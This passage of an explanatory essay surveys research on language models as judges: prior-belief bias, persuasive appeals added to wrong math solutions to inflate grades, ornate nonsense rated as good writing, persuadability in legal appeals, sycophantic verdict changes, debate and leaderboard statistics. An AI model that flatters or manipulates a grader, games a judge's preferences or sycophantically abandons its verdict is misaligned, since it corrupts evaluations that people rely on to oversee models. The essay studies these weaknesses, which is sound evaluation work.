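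The five-point gap in this example is much larger than usual. Across all the harmful claims, the average gap between a claim and its negation was 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The largest average gap for any model and type of claim was about 3.4 points.

Zahraei and colleagues report that a bare assertion in line with a model's training could outscore a well-made argument for the other side, even when they told the model to judge only the rhetoric. In the most extreme cases, the assertion scored 6 or 7 and the argument scored 1 or 2.

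### Are false claims just harder to argue?

A low score for an argument that bleach cures COVID-19 may be fair, because its writer has to invent or misuse evidence and a judge should mark down weak reasoning. This objection applies to most comparisons between developed arguments on opposite sides, since two texts with the same structure can still differ in how good their reasons are. It also applies to two further tests by Zahraei and colleagues. In one, seven models scored debate speeches with the same structure, and Gemma-2-9B gave the true side 2.2 points more than the false side when the topic was a harmful claim. In the other, the models scored well-written essays, and GPT-4o-mini took 2.8 points off for a harmful conclusion.

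The bare statements avoid this difficulty because they contain no reasons, good or bad. The human raters didn't read "persuasive" as "likely to be believed", and a sentence hardly persuades readers of something they already believe. That reading could still be used to defend the model's 6, since most people would believe that bleach is no cure.

Another control uses a fictional person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. Zahraei and colleagues trained one copy of OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, on 1,002 invented documents that praised him, and another copy on 836 that criticised him. There are no facts about Anvik, so neither copy can be more accurate than the other. After the favourable training, the score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. After the unfavourable training, the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to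 7.

These cases are extreme. On average, the favourable training raised the scores of bare praise by about 1.2 points and lowered those of strong criticism by about 1.1. The ratings were also erratic before training, when the model gave "Soriel Anvik is educated" a 7 and "Soriel Anvik is smart" a 1. Even so, the two kinds of training moved the averages in opposite directions, which is good evidence that a belief can change a score without any difference in truth. It is less certain how much of the gap on real claims comes from belief, because the training was intensive and the experiment used one small model.

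A third check uses pairs of statements about different social groups. Gemma-2-9B gave a score of 7 to the statement that Black people should be allowed to own property and 1 to the same statement about white people, with the explanation that the latter perpetuated racism. The two statements are equally acceptable and equally unsupported, so the difference can't come from how hard they are to argue. Zahraei and colleagues blame safety training data that contains many claims of white superiority for the model to refuse and few or none about other groups.

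### What the judges wrote about their scores

Zahraei and colleagues also read the explanations that eight models gave when they scored a bare assertion at 5 or more. Of these explanations, 1% cited specific studies that the text did not mention, and 11% appealed vaguely to experts or consensus. The other 88% described the text as lacking evidence, despite the high score. One model gave 6 to the statement that you can't tell people's sexual orientation from how they look or act, with the explanation that the statement lacked support but was persuasive as a simple and generally accepted truth.

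The 88% is a share of these failures, not of all verdicts. It also relies on what the models wrote about themselves, which may not match how they reached the score. Still, the figure suggests that teaching judges to spot missing evidence would achieve little, since they had usually spotted it.

None of four prompts removed the bias on harmful claims and misinformation, not even one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. Zahraei and colleagues also report that telling the model to set agreement aside made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. This is weak evidence that the instruction backfires, because an instruction with no effect would make the bias slightly worse about half the time. When OLMo had to explain its reasoning before scoring debate speeches, however, its preference for the true side on harmful topics rose from 0.36 points to 2.86.

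Training may be a better place to intervene. The developers of Tulu-3, an open model, released versions from several stages of its training. Its average gap on misinformation was 2.44 points after training on sample answers, 3.29 after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 3.14 after a final stage. Haverals and Martin suspect that training on human preferences contributes to the bias against AI labels, but they didn't compare models before and after that training. Most of the judges that Zahraei and colleagues tested were small or old, and stronger models may separate belief from quality better.

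### Having each writer argue both sides

Prior-belief bias is most harmful when a judge compares arguments on opposite sides of a question. If every argument supports the same claim, the judge's opinion of that claim affects all the scores, though it may push them so close to one end of the scale that they barely differ. A researcher who needs both sides can have each writer argue both for and against the claim.

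Suppose a judge adds 2 points to speeches for the side it agrees with, and that writer X's speeches deserve a 4 and writer Y's a 3 on either side. Y wins 5 to 4 when arguing the favoured side, and X wins 6 to 3 when they switch. Counting wins would show a draw, but X's average score is 5 and Y's is 4, which matches the true difference of one point. Averaging restores this difference only if the bonus is the same for both writers and no score reaches the top of the scale. If the scale ended at 7 and X's speeches deserved a 6 and Y's a 5, X's favoured speech would score 7 instead of 8, and X's average lead would shrink to half a point.

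## Experiments with text that sways the judge

Most model judges give a wrong mathematics answer a slightly higher mark if it includes a request for approval. OpenAI's models have rated ornate nonsense as good writing. In a test with real legal disputes, every judge favoured the more skilful advocate to some extent. But openness to persuasion can also be useful, because a judge that reads both sides' arguments can learn from them.

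### Appeals added to wrong answers

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, chose mathematics because flattery can't make a wrong answer right. They took up to 100 questions from each of five test sets and 40 from a sixth, and had GPT-4o write a solution to each with a deliberate error in the calculation, the logic or the notation. Fourteen judges, the newest of them GPT-4.1 mini, scored the solutions from 0 to 5. They then scored the same solutions with one of seven kinds of persuasive appeal added. For two sizes of the same model, these are the average changes in score over the six sets:

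| Appeal | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (the judge has approved such reasoning before) | +2.4% | +4.0% |
| Reciprocity (the writer's effort deserves recognition) | +2.1% | +2.6% |
| Identity (a judge that values logic will agree) | +1.5% | +1.1% |
| Majority (most people agree) | +1.4% | −0.4% |
| Authority (an expert has checked the answer) | +1.4% | +0.9% |
| Flattery (the judge is an expert) | +1.1% | +0.9% |
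| Pity (the writer worked in hard circumstances) | +0.8% | −1.7% |

Most of the appeals swayed the larger model slightly less, but the two strongest swayed it more. Hwang and colleagues also conclude that a larger size does little to protect a model.

The paper's headline figure, an average rise of up to 8%, is the worst result for one judge on one set of questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score for the 40 competition problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19 when the solutions appealed to consistency. GPT-4o, the most robust judge, showed no rise above 4.2%.

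Hwang and colleagues count an appeal as successful if it raises the average score at all. Across four judges and six sets of questions, reciprocity succeeded in 23 of 24 cases, consistency in 22, majority in 11 and pity in 7. An appeal with no effect would succeed about half the time, so the claim that most people agree had no overall effect. Pity seems to have lowered scores, perhaps because the writer who asked for it also admitted that the solution might have limitations.

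The judges scored the wrong solutions generously even without the appeals. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them an average of about 4.1 out of 5, and Qwen2.5-72B gave about 3.5 on five of the six sets. Some of this may be fair, since a solution with one slip can deserve partial credit. But overlooking the error does more harm than adding a tenth of a point for flattery, unless that tenth decides the ranking.

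Hwang and colleagues also found that several appeals together raised scores more than one alone, and that appeals worked when the judge compared two solutions. Prompts designed to counter the appeals reduced their effect but did not remove it. *Turning Bias into Bugs*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that an attacker can learn a judge's stylistic preferences and exploit them.

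### When an appeal belongs in the text

When a judge grades a mathematics solution, any effect of these appeals on the score is an error. In a campaign speech, however, a statement that most doctors support a plan may be one of the better reasons given, so a higher score for including it doesn't by itself show bias.

A speech that praises its listeners' good sense is trying to persuade the people it was written for. Praising the fairness of the model that grades the speech does nothing for those listeners, so a higher score for it is an error in any genre. Five of the seven appeals, including the two strongest, address the grader. Only the appeals to majority opinion and expert authority could appear unchanged in an ordinary speech.

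For those two, as with length, the right score depends on whether the judge is rating the argument or predicting its effect. A researcher could measure how much an expert endorsement sways readers by adding it to half the copies of a speech, then compare the change in readers' views with the change in the judge's score. The mathematics results can't replace this experiment, because a judge may be easier to sway on a speech, where it has no calculation to check, or it may react to endorsements about as much as people do.

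### Ornate nonsense

Pretentious prose is harder to separate from a story than an appeal to the grader is, because difficult language is sometimes what makes the story good. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate the literary quality of increasingly far-fetched versions of a short text out of 10, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP news report published in The Star. The work had not been peer reviewed, and the report includes neither the scores nor the number of tests.

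Heilig started with "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then made many versions of it using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The most extreme versions were almost meaningless, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on.

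Few readers would call the three plain sentences good writing, so a model might rate the nonsense higher only because the plain version is dull. A stricter test would take an ornate passage that makes sense and swap nouns between its sentences, which would keep the vocabulary and most of the rhythm but destroy the meaning. If a judge gave both versions the same score, its scores would not depend on the passage's meaning.

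*What is Good?* (2026) took the opposite approach, weakening good literary passages one feature at a time and recording how two models' scores changed. The scores depended much more on structure and voice than on vocabulary. Making the voice generic lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by only 0.4. If GPT judges in the same way, fancy words alone may not explain Heilig's result. His extreme versions also broke sentences into fragments and replaced a flat voice with a prophetic one, and either change could have raised the scores. Asking the models for their reasons might not settle the question, since the same study found that models' stated reasons did not always match their scores.

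Heilig also added nonsense to an argument for GPT to evaluate, and found that this could shift the verdict in either direction. A lower mark may be fair, because the nonsense makes the argument harder to follow, but a higher mark is difficult to defend. Length bias might explain the higher mark, because the argument is now longer, but prior-belief bias can't if the claim stays the same. Adding the same number of plain, irrelevant words instead would show how much of the rise came from length.

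Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that nonsense could short-circuit a model's judgment, but doubted that people were very different. He expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots. The Star mentions no human ratings of the sentences, so we can't tell from Heilig's results whether Shevlin is right. The short-story study by Ismayilzada and colleagues gives his view some support, because elaborate language seemed to appeal to lay readers as well as to model judges. But even if people and models were equally easy to fool, the models could do more damage, because one model may judge thousands of texts. Shevlin gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

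Repeating these tests may be difficult. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that somebody at OpenAI had modified it to recognise them. The models could also have learned the label from his published account, but in either case new tests need new sentences.

### Did model judges shape GPT-5's prose?

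In August 2025 Heilig suggested that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write text that other language models rate highly, whether or not people find it coherent. Tests of the finished model can't confirm this hypothesis about its training.

The idea is plausible because repeated selection magnifies a small bias. Imagine that a model writes 16 drafts of a passage and the developer trains it on the draft that a judge scores highest. The drafts vary equally and independently in quality and in ornateness, and the judge gives ornateness half as much weight as quality. The highest of 16 random draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft's ornateness will exceed the average by

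0.5 / √(1 + 0.5²) × 1.77 ≈ 0.79 standard deviations

and its quality by twice that, 1.58. If training moves the model all the way to the winning drafts, and new drafts vary as much as the old ones did, five rounds will raise ornateness by almost 4 standard deviations. By then an average passage is more ornate than nearly anything the model wrote at the start, though nobody asked for ornate prose. Heilig told AFP that companies increasingly use models to judge one another's work, so that a taste for nonsense could pass from one version to the next.

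But GPT-5 could have developed its prose style without model judges. People who rated its drafts may have read quickly and rewarded whatever sounded impressive. GPT-5 may also have learned to imitate the experimental fiction and poetry in its original training text, and reproduced how it sounds better than what it means.

The most direct evidence would be OpenAI's records, which would show whether model judges scored creative writing during training and what instructions they had. Without those records, researchers could train two copies of an open model on the same writing prompts, one rewarded by a model judge and the other by human readers. If only the first drifted towards nonsense, model judges can cause the problem, though this wouldn't show that they caused it in GPT-5. If both drifted, human raters would be enough to explain it. Versions saved before and after this stage of training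 would show whether the taste for nonsense was there before it began.

High ratings for GPT-5's prose from other companies' models would be weaker evidence. Those models were trained on much of the same text, so they could share GPT-5's preferences even if they hadn't learned them from a judge.

*POLARIS* (2026), on small models that write long stories, includes a scoring guide that penalises language that sounds plausible but means nothing on inspection. The guide also penalises metaphors piled up over many sentences, even when each one works, but makes an exception for elevated prose that varies in density. To test whether such instructions help, a researcher could have the same judge score Heilig's sentences and some good ornate fiction, with and without the guide. If the guide lowered both sets of scores equally, it would only be making the judge penalise ornate language.

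### Advocates before a model judge

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested models as judges in 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in all 15, which suggests that competent lawyers could defend either outcome. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, half for each side. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, read the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates, then named the winner.

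Each advocate appeared at random on either side of a case. If the arguments made no difference to a judge, every advocate would therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability by a pair of advocates as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / (2n)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other 25, p is 50/200 = 0.25, which is the stronger advocate's win rate minus one half.

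All 20 judges could be persuaded to some degree. The stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge, when averaged over all pairs of advocates. In the most uneven pairing, it won 63% to 91% of the time.

A low score on this measure can mean either that a judge sticks to its own view of the case or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to distinguish these explanations. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they asked for a verdict on the facts alone and then, in a new prompt, added an argument for the losing side.

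| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate, most uneven pair | Verdict changed when order reversed | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

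The first three judges used the higher of the study's two reasoning settings. The last two columns for Gemini come from version 3.1 because the earlier version was no longer available.

GPT-5 nano is probably the worst judge in the table, although anyone choosing by persuadability alone would pick it because it looks the hardest to persuade in the first column. The other two columns suggest that it could barely weigh arguments at all. Reversing the order changed 58% of its verdicts, about what chance would produce, and it usually changed its verdict when it was given only one side. Gemini 3 Pro has a similar score in the first column and almost always kept its verdict in the other tests. DeepSeek was fairly stable when the order changed but ruled for the better advocate nine times in ten.

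Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11% of the time after a one-sided argument in a fresh prompt that didn't show its earlier verdict, but 55% of the time when the argument followed its verdict in a conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They argue that the problem largely disappears when two advocates disagree, because there is no single user's opinion to agree with.

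### Better points or better prose?

Being persuaded may have improved the judges' decisions if the stronger advocates won by raising points that the others missed, but probably not if they won by stating the same points more smoothly. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. Each of two advocates then argued against itself before four judges, with the summary given to only one side.

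The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons. Its win rate was 56% to 68% for GPT-4o, the weakest advocate overall, and 51% to 59% for GPT-5.1, the strongest. Content therefore seems to matter, and the weaker advocate gained more from help with it. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. That overstates the certainty, because the eight results are not independent. The four judges decided the same cases and may share tastes.

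However, giving all the advocates the summary hardly reduced the gaps between them. Either the better advocates used the same material better, or their prose swayed the judges.

The judges also differed in their preference for arguments with more points. The advocate who made more separate points won 59% of the time when Qwen3-8B judged with reasoning, but 43% when Gemini 3 Pro judged on its lower reasoning setting. An advocate who wrote to suit one judge could therefore lose with the other, and a panel of both would partly cancel out these preferences.

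### Two law graduates

To compare the judges' preferences with expert opinion, Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments. The arguments in each pair supported the same side, and the graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs (56%), for a kappa of 0.12.

Their overall rankings of the advocates are still informative:

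| Advocate | First graduate's win rate | Second graduate's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 48% |

Both graduates and the model judges preferred GPT-5.1. The judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the judges respond to some features the graduates considered unimportant. This is likely for the first graduate, who ranked Gemini well below the rest. It is less certain for the second, because each advocate appeared in only 90 pairs and that graduate's three lowest win rates are too close to rank reliably.

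The graduates also predicted which of two arguments for the same side would persuade a judge, whereas the model judges decided who should win the case. Asking the models the graduates' question would allow a direct comparison. The study can't show whether models are easier to sway than people, because it didn't ask human judges to decide the cases from the same arguments. Human judges might also side with GPT-5.1 over GPT-4o 70% of the time.

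### Debate as a reply

Persuasion can make a judge more accurate if it is easier to argue for the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story. The models could read and quote the story, but the judge could not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. The models are now old, but the experiment is still a useful counterexample to the idea that a good judge should resist persuasion.

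A simple calculation combines this result with the legal study. Let t be the advantage of arguing for the right answer, and s the advantage of being the better advocate. If the better advocate argues for the wrong answer, the judge is right with probability

P(right) = logistic(t − s)

With equally skilled debaters, s is 0, and the model judges' 76% gives t = 1.15. Gemini 3 Pro's 67% in the most uneven legal pairing gives s = 0.72, and DeepSeek's 90% gives s = 2.2. If the same skill gaps applied to questions about a story, Gemini would still be right about 61% of the time when the better advocate argued for the wrong answer, but DeepSeek would be right only about 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

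The danger is probably smaller for factual questions than these figures suggest. The legal cases had no clear answer, which left more room for an advocate's skill, whereas a quotation can settle a question about a story. But the calculation shows why debate works best when the advocates are evenly matched. It helps to use the same model on both sides and to have the debaters swap answers and argue again.

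Debate helps less when a judge must choose the better of two stories, because neither side has the advantage of arguing for the truth. It might still correct some errors. An advocate for a plainer story could quote Heilig's line about the eschaton and ask what it means, which might help a judge that was impressed by how the line sounds. But a skilful advocate could also convince a judge that a difficult passage is nonsense when careful readers would admire it. A researcher could test which happens more often on LitBench by having a judge choose between pairs of stories with and without a debate, then counting how often the verdicts in each condition match the readers' votes.

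## Leaderboards, panels of judges and correction with human ratings

Public leaderboards rank language models as story writers, often using scores from other language models. Some average the scores of several judges, hoping their mistakes will cancel out, but averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges make. Human ratings of a sample of the stories can correct it, though once people have rated that sample, the judges' scores usually add little information.

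### How two leaderboards work

Lech Mazur publishes one of these leaderboards, *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4*, on GitHub. Each of 23 models wrote about 400 stories of 600 to 800 words. Every story had to include up to ten elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. One prompt included a natural history illustrator, an infinity symbol pendant, a rooftop canal system and a wish to find the place where echoes are born. Language models also chose the combinations of elements and rated how well the elements fitted together.

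Seven model judges scored each story from 0 to 10 on 18 questions. Eight questions covered craft, such as plot, originality and prose, and made up 60% of the score. The other ten covered how well the story used each element. The benchmark averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, so a low score lowers the result a little more than in an ordinary average. For example, two equally weighted scores of 9 and 4 give ((3 + 2)/2)² = 6.25 instead of 6.5. GPT-5.2 came first with 8.51 and Llama 4 Maverick last with 5.78.

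Nobody checked these scores against human ratings. The benchmark's page acknowledges this but argues that the ratings are consistent enough to suggest that "something real is being measured". Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.84 between the scores for craft and the scores for use of the elements, which is easier to judge. But a judge that favors a story may mark it up on every question, and a harsh judge may mark every story down on every question. Either would produce a high correlation even if the craft scores were wrong.

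The benchmark also recalculates the ranking with each judge removed in turn. No model moved more than three places, and GPT-5.2 never fell below second. Its high rank therefore doesn't depend on the one GPT model among the judges. This check can't detect a preference that all seven judges share, because the six remaining judges still have it.

Epoch AI labels the benchmark's original version "Flawed" on its page *Lech Mazur Writing* and has stopped updating the results. The benchmark has since switched from 0–10 scores to pairwise comparisons, which are converted into ratings with an average of zero. These ratings depend on which models are in the pool. If three models have ratings of 1, 0 and −1 and a new model enters two points above the best of them, the average rises to 0.75. Resetting the average to zero lowers the older models to 0.25, −0.75 and −1.75, although their stories haven't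 changed. Epoch AI therefore can't use the new ratings to track progress over time.

EQ-Bench Creative Writing uses a single judge. According to Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, each model responds three times to each of 32 prompts, producing 96 pieces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores each piece against a rubric and then compares pieces in pairs. Glicko-2, a rating system designed for chess, turns the wins and their margins into a ranking.

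In the study by Fein and colleagues, this judge did no better than chance on pairs of model-written stories. Its task on the leaderboard is easier because the models differ widely in strength and scores are averaged over many pieces. But every piece on the leaderboard is model-written, and no second judge offsets Claude's preferences.

EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* also describes a test of models as judges, in which a judge scores creative writing by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. One measure of the judge's success is how well its scores correlate with the 19 models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. But Arena voters ask about all kinds of things, including code, so a judge could do well on this measure by recognising the polish of generally stronger models, even if it had little sense of what makes a good story.

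Surge AI had expert writers make more than 5,000 blind comparisons for its own leaderboard, and claims that EQ-Bench agreed with them as little as 43% of the time. That figure is the worst case rather than the average, and Surge AI has an interest in the result because it runs a platform for human ratings. The claim deserves an independent test because random guessing would agree with the writers about half the time.

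### What a panel can remove

A panel works well against faults that only one judge has. If one of seven judges adds 0.7 points to its own stories, their average score rises by only 0.1. Random errors also shrink, but by how much depends on whether the judges make the same ones. Let s² be the variance of each judge's error and r the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of the average error for k judges is

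[k s² + k(k − 1) r s²] / k² = s² (r + (1 − r)/k)

This is the share of a single judge's error variance that remains:

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 7 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 66% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 91% | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.6, seven judges remove only about a third of the variance. They are equivalent to about one and a half independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that to two.

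Using a panel of judges doesn't remove a bias that all its members share. If every judge adds half a point for ornate prose, so does the panel. Adding judges can even make the leaderboard more misleading, because it narrows the published margin of error around a score that is still half a point too high.

Leaderboards can easily publish the correlation between judges' scores, but this does not reveal how strongly the judges' errors correlate. Each score reflects the story's quality plus an error. If quality and error each have a variance of 1 and the errors correlate at 0.6, two judges' scores correlate at (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. If quality has a variance of 4 and the errors are independent, still with a variance of 1, the scores correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. The score correlation is the same in both cases, but the average of seven judges would correlate with quality at 0.78 in the first and 0.98 in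 the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings.

### Errors that six judges shared

In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025) found an error that a panel missed. They had six small open models write about 15,000 poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, whose verse follows strict rules on line length, rhyme and tone. Each prompt specified a form, a poet to imitate, a theme, an emotion and an image. All six models then scored the poems from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including prosody (how well a poem followed the rules of sound and rhythm).

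The researchers chose the three writers that the judges rated highest, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, and had people score 50 poems by each. Qwen's poems averaged 4.46 for prosody and Gemma's 1.72. Gemma often wrote lines of seven characters when the prompt asked for five, and one of its Chinese lines ended in the English word "blown". The judges had the requested form in front of them but gave Gemma's poems nearly the same ratings as Qwen's. This table shows the rank correlation between the human scores and the average of the six judges:

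| Quality | All 150 poems | Gemma's 50 poems |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Language | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Emotion | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Prosody | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Imagery and structure | 0.10 | 0.11 |

On Gemma's poems, the panel's scores reflected much of what people saw in the theme and language, but its prosody scores were uninformative. Their negative correlation with human ratings could easily be due to chance. Averaging six judges therefore didn't help measure prosody, the quality that most clearly separated Gemma's poems from Qwen's. A short program that counted the characters in each line would have caught some of the faults that all six judges missed.

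Ma and colleagues call this an "echo chamber", in which models trained on similar data reinforce one another's errors. They also cite the fact that the judges' scores favoured different writers. This is poor evidence for an echo chamber, and much less convincing than the prosody result, because judges that favour different writers are not making the same error.

The low correlations for the whole set have other possible causes. The sample for human rating covered only the three writers the judges scored highest, which left fewer differences to detect. Qwen's poems averaged 4.96 out of 5 for imagery, leaving hardly any variation to predict. One of the two human raters was also an author of the paper, and the paper is inconsistent about whether one or both of them scored each poem. All six judges were small models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a stronger panel might apply the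 rules more accurately.

### Comparing each story with a reference

Another approach gives the judge a good story to measure others against. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used the 12 *New Yorker* stories from *Art or Artifice?*, along with the three model-written versions of each. For each of 14 questions about creativity, the judge compared a model's story with the *New Yorker* original in both orders, rating it from significantly worse (−2) to significantly better (+2). A story passed a question if it was on average no more than slightly worse than the original, and its score was the number of questions it passed.

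The researchers then checked how often the judge ranked two model-written stories in the same order as experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 0.64, when it answered yes or no about each story alone, to 0.75 with the new method. The abstract gives the gain as 15%, but the results show 11 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.72 and Qwen2-72B's from 0.58 to 0.61.

Twelve plots with three versions each make only 36 pairs, so Claude's improvement means it put about four more pairs in the right order. Li and colleagues also chose the pass mark using the same stories. Claude's average rank correlation with the experts was 0.49 at the mark they chose but 0.20 to 0.37 at the three others they tried. All four were higher than its 0.14 with the old method, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than the headline figure.

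The reference may not even be the main reason for it. The new method also told the judge to analyse the story before giving a verdict. When Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately, they got these rank correlations:

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Reference only | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Analysis only | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.22 |

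When Claude analysed the story first, adding a reference story raised its correlation by only 0.04. A developer without a suitable one could therefore get most of the benefit by changing the prompt to ask for the analysis.

A second test used stories in which Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*, fights a pterodactyl. Qwen2-72B's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.78 with the same pass mark, which is better evidence that the method works on other stories. But the researchers had no professional story to use as the reference, so they used GPT-4's stories, which experts had consistently rated highest. That gave the new method information from the human ratings that the old one didn't have.

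Showing a judge a reference can make it less likely to give every story top marks, but the judge may still prefer machine text to the reference. Correcting that preference requires human ratings of the texts the judge is scoring.

### Using human ratings to correct the judge

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. To estimate readers' average score for a system's stories, a researcher has the judge score all the stories and has people rate a random sample of them. The researcher then takes the judge's average for all the stories and adds the average human score in the sample minus the average judge score in the sample.

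Imagine a judge that scores almost everything near 5 out of 5. It reads 1,000 stories by each of two systems, and people rate 100 of each:

| Average score | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, all 1,000 stories | 4.94 | 4.96 |
| Judge, the 100 rated stories | 4.92 | 4.97 |
| People, the same 100 stories | 3.30 | 3.70 |

The corrected scores are

X: 4.94 + (3.30 − 4.92) = 3.32

Y: 4.96 + (3.70 − 4.97) = 3.69

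The judge's scores for the two systems differ by 0.02 points, and the corrected scores differ by 0.37. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the corrected gap is about 0.28, so Y is probably better. But the corrected scores are almost the same as the human averages, 3.30 and 3.70. The correction removed the inflation in the judge's scores, and nearly all the information about which system was better came from the 200 human ratings.

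Each system needs its own human sample because a judge may overrate one system more than another. Applying X's correction of −1.62 to Y would give Y a score of 3.34 and hide most of its lead over X. The sample must also be random. If people rated only the best stories, where the judge's high scores are more accurate, the correction would be too small for the rest.

Human ratings quickly become expensive for a leaderboard. Rating 100 stories by each of the 23 models Mazur ranked would take 2,300 ratings, and the margins of error would still be much wider than the gaps between the top models. GPT-5.2 led the next model by 0.04 points. If human scores on the same scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, confirming a gap that small would take roughly 11,000 independent ratings for each model.

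### How much the judge adds

The plain correction gives the judge's scores full weight, even if they are mostly noise. A refined version sets a weight λ:

estimate = H + λ (J_all − J_sample)

H is the average human rating in the sample, and J_all and J_sample are the judge's average scores for all the stories and for the sample. If the judge scored the sample lower than the full set, the sample's stories were probably weaker than average, so the formula raises the human average. How much it should raise it depends on how well the judge's scores predict human ratings.

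Let σ_H and σ_J be the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, and ρ the correlation between them. When the judge has scored a very large number of texts, J_all contains almost no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate with n human ratings is

(σ_H² + λ²σ_J² − 2λρσ_Hσ_J) / n

The best weight is λ = ρσ_H/σ_J, which reduces the variance to

σ_H² (1 − ρ²) / n

Without a judge, it would be σ_H²/n. The judge therefore makes n human ratings worth at most n/(1 − ρ²).

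With the best weighting, a judge whose scores correlate at 0.3 with human ratings makes 100 of those ratings as informative as about 110 (100/0.91). The plain correction gives the judge full weight. If the judge's scores vary as much as the human ones, this raises the variance to 1.4 times the human-only figure, so the 100 ratings are only as informative as about 71 would be without the judge.

The same formula applies to pairwise comparisons, for example when estimating how often readers prefer system X to system Y. If the human and model verdicts are both evenly split, ρ equals Cohen's kappa, which is twice the accuracy minus one:

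| Judge's accuracy | ρ | What 100 human verdicts become worth |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.18 | 103 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 127 |
| 78% | 0.56 | 146 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 196 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 278 |

The first figure is the accuracy of the best model Chen and colleagues tested on replies from ChangeMyView. The next two are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the best reward models on LitBench. The gain may be smaller on model-written stories. Claude would have added nothing to human verdicts on the pairs where it did no better than chance. Based roughly on the rank correlations, 100 human ratings of the Tang poems combined with the six judges' ratings would have been as useful as 101 to 111 human ratings alone, depending on the quality being rated.

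These gains are modest and don't justify replacing most of the human ratings, but judge scores cost so little that a 27% larger effective sample may still be worth having.

### A limit for questions with right answers

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a stricter limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier: LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data* (2024). If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating, no method of this kind can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge marks.

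A yes-or-no test shows where the limit comes from. The judge answers each question itself and marks the model right when their answers match. Suppose that each gets 80 of 100 questions right, and that they are never both wrong. They then agree on 60 questions and disagree on 40, and the model is right on 20 of those 40. When the judge marks an answer wrong, it is mistaken half the time. The squared correlation between its marks and the correct ones is

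ρ² = (60/80) × (20/40) = 0.375

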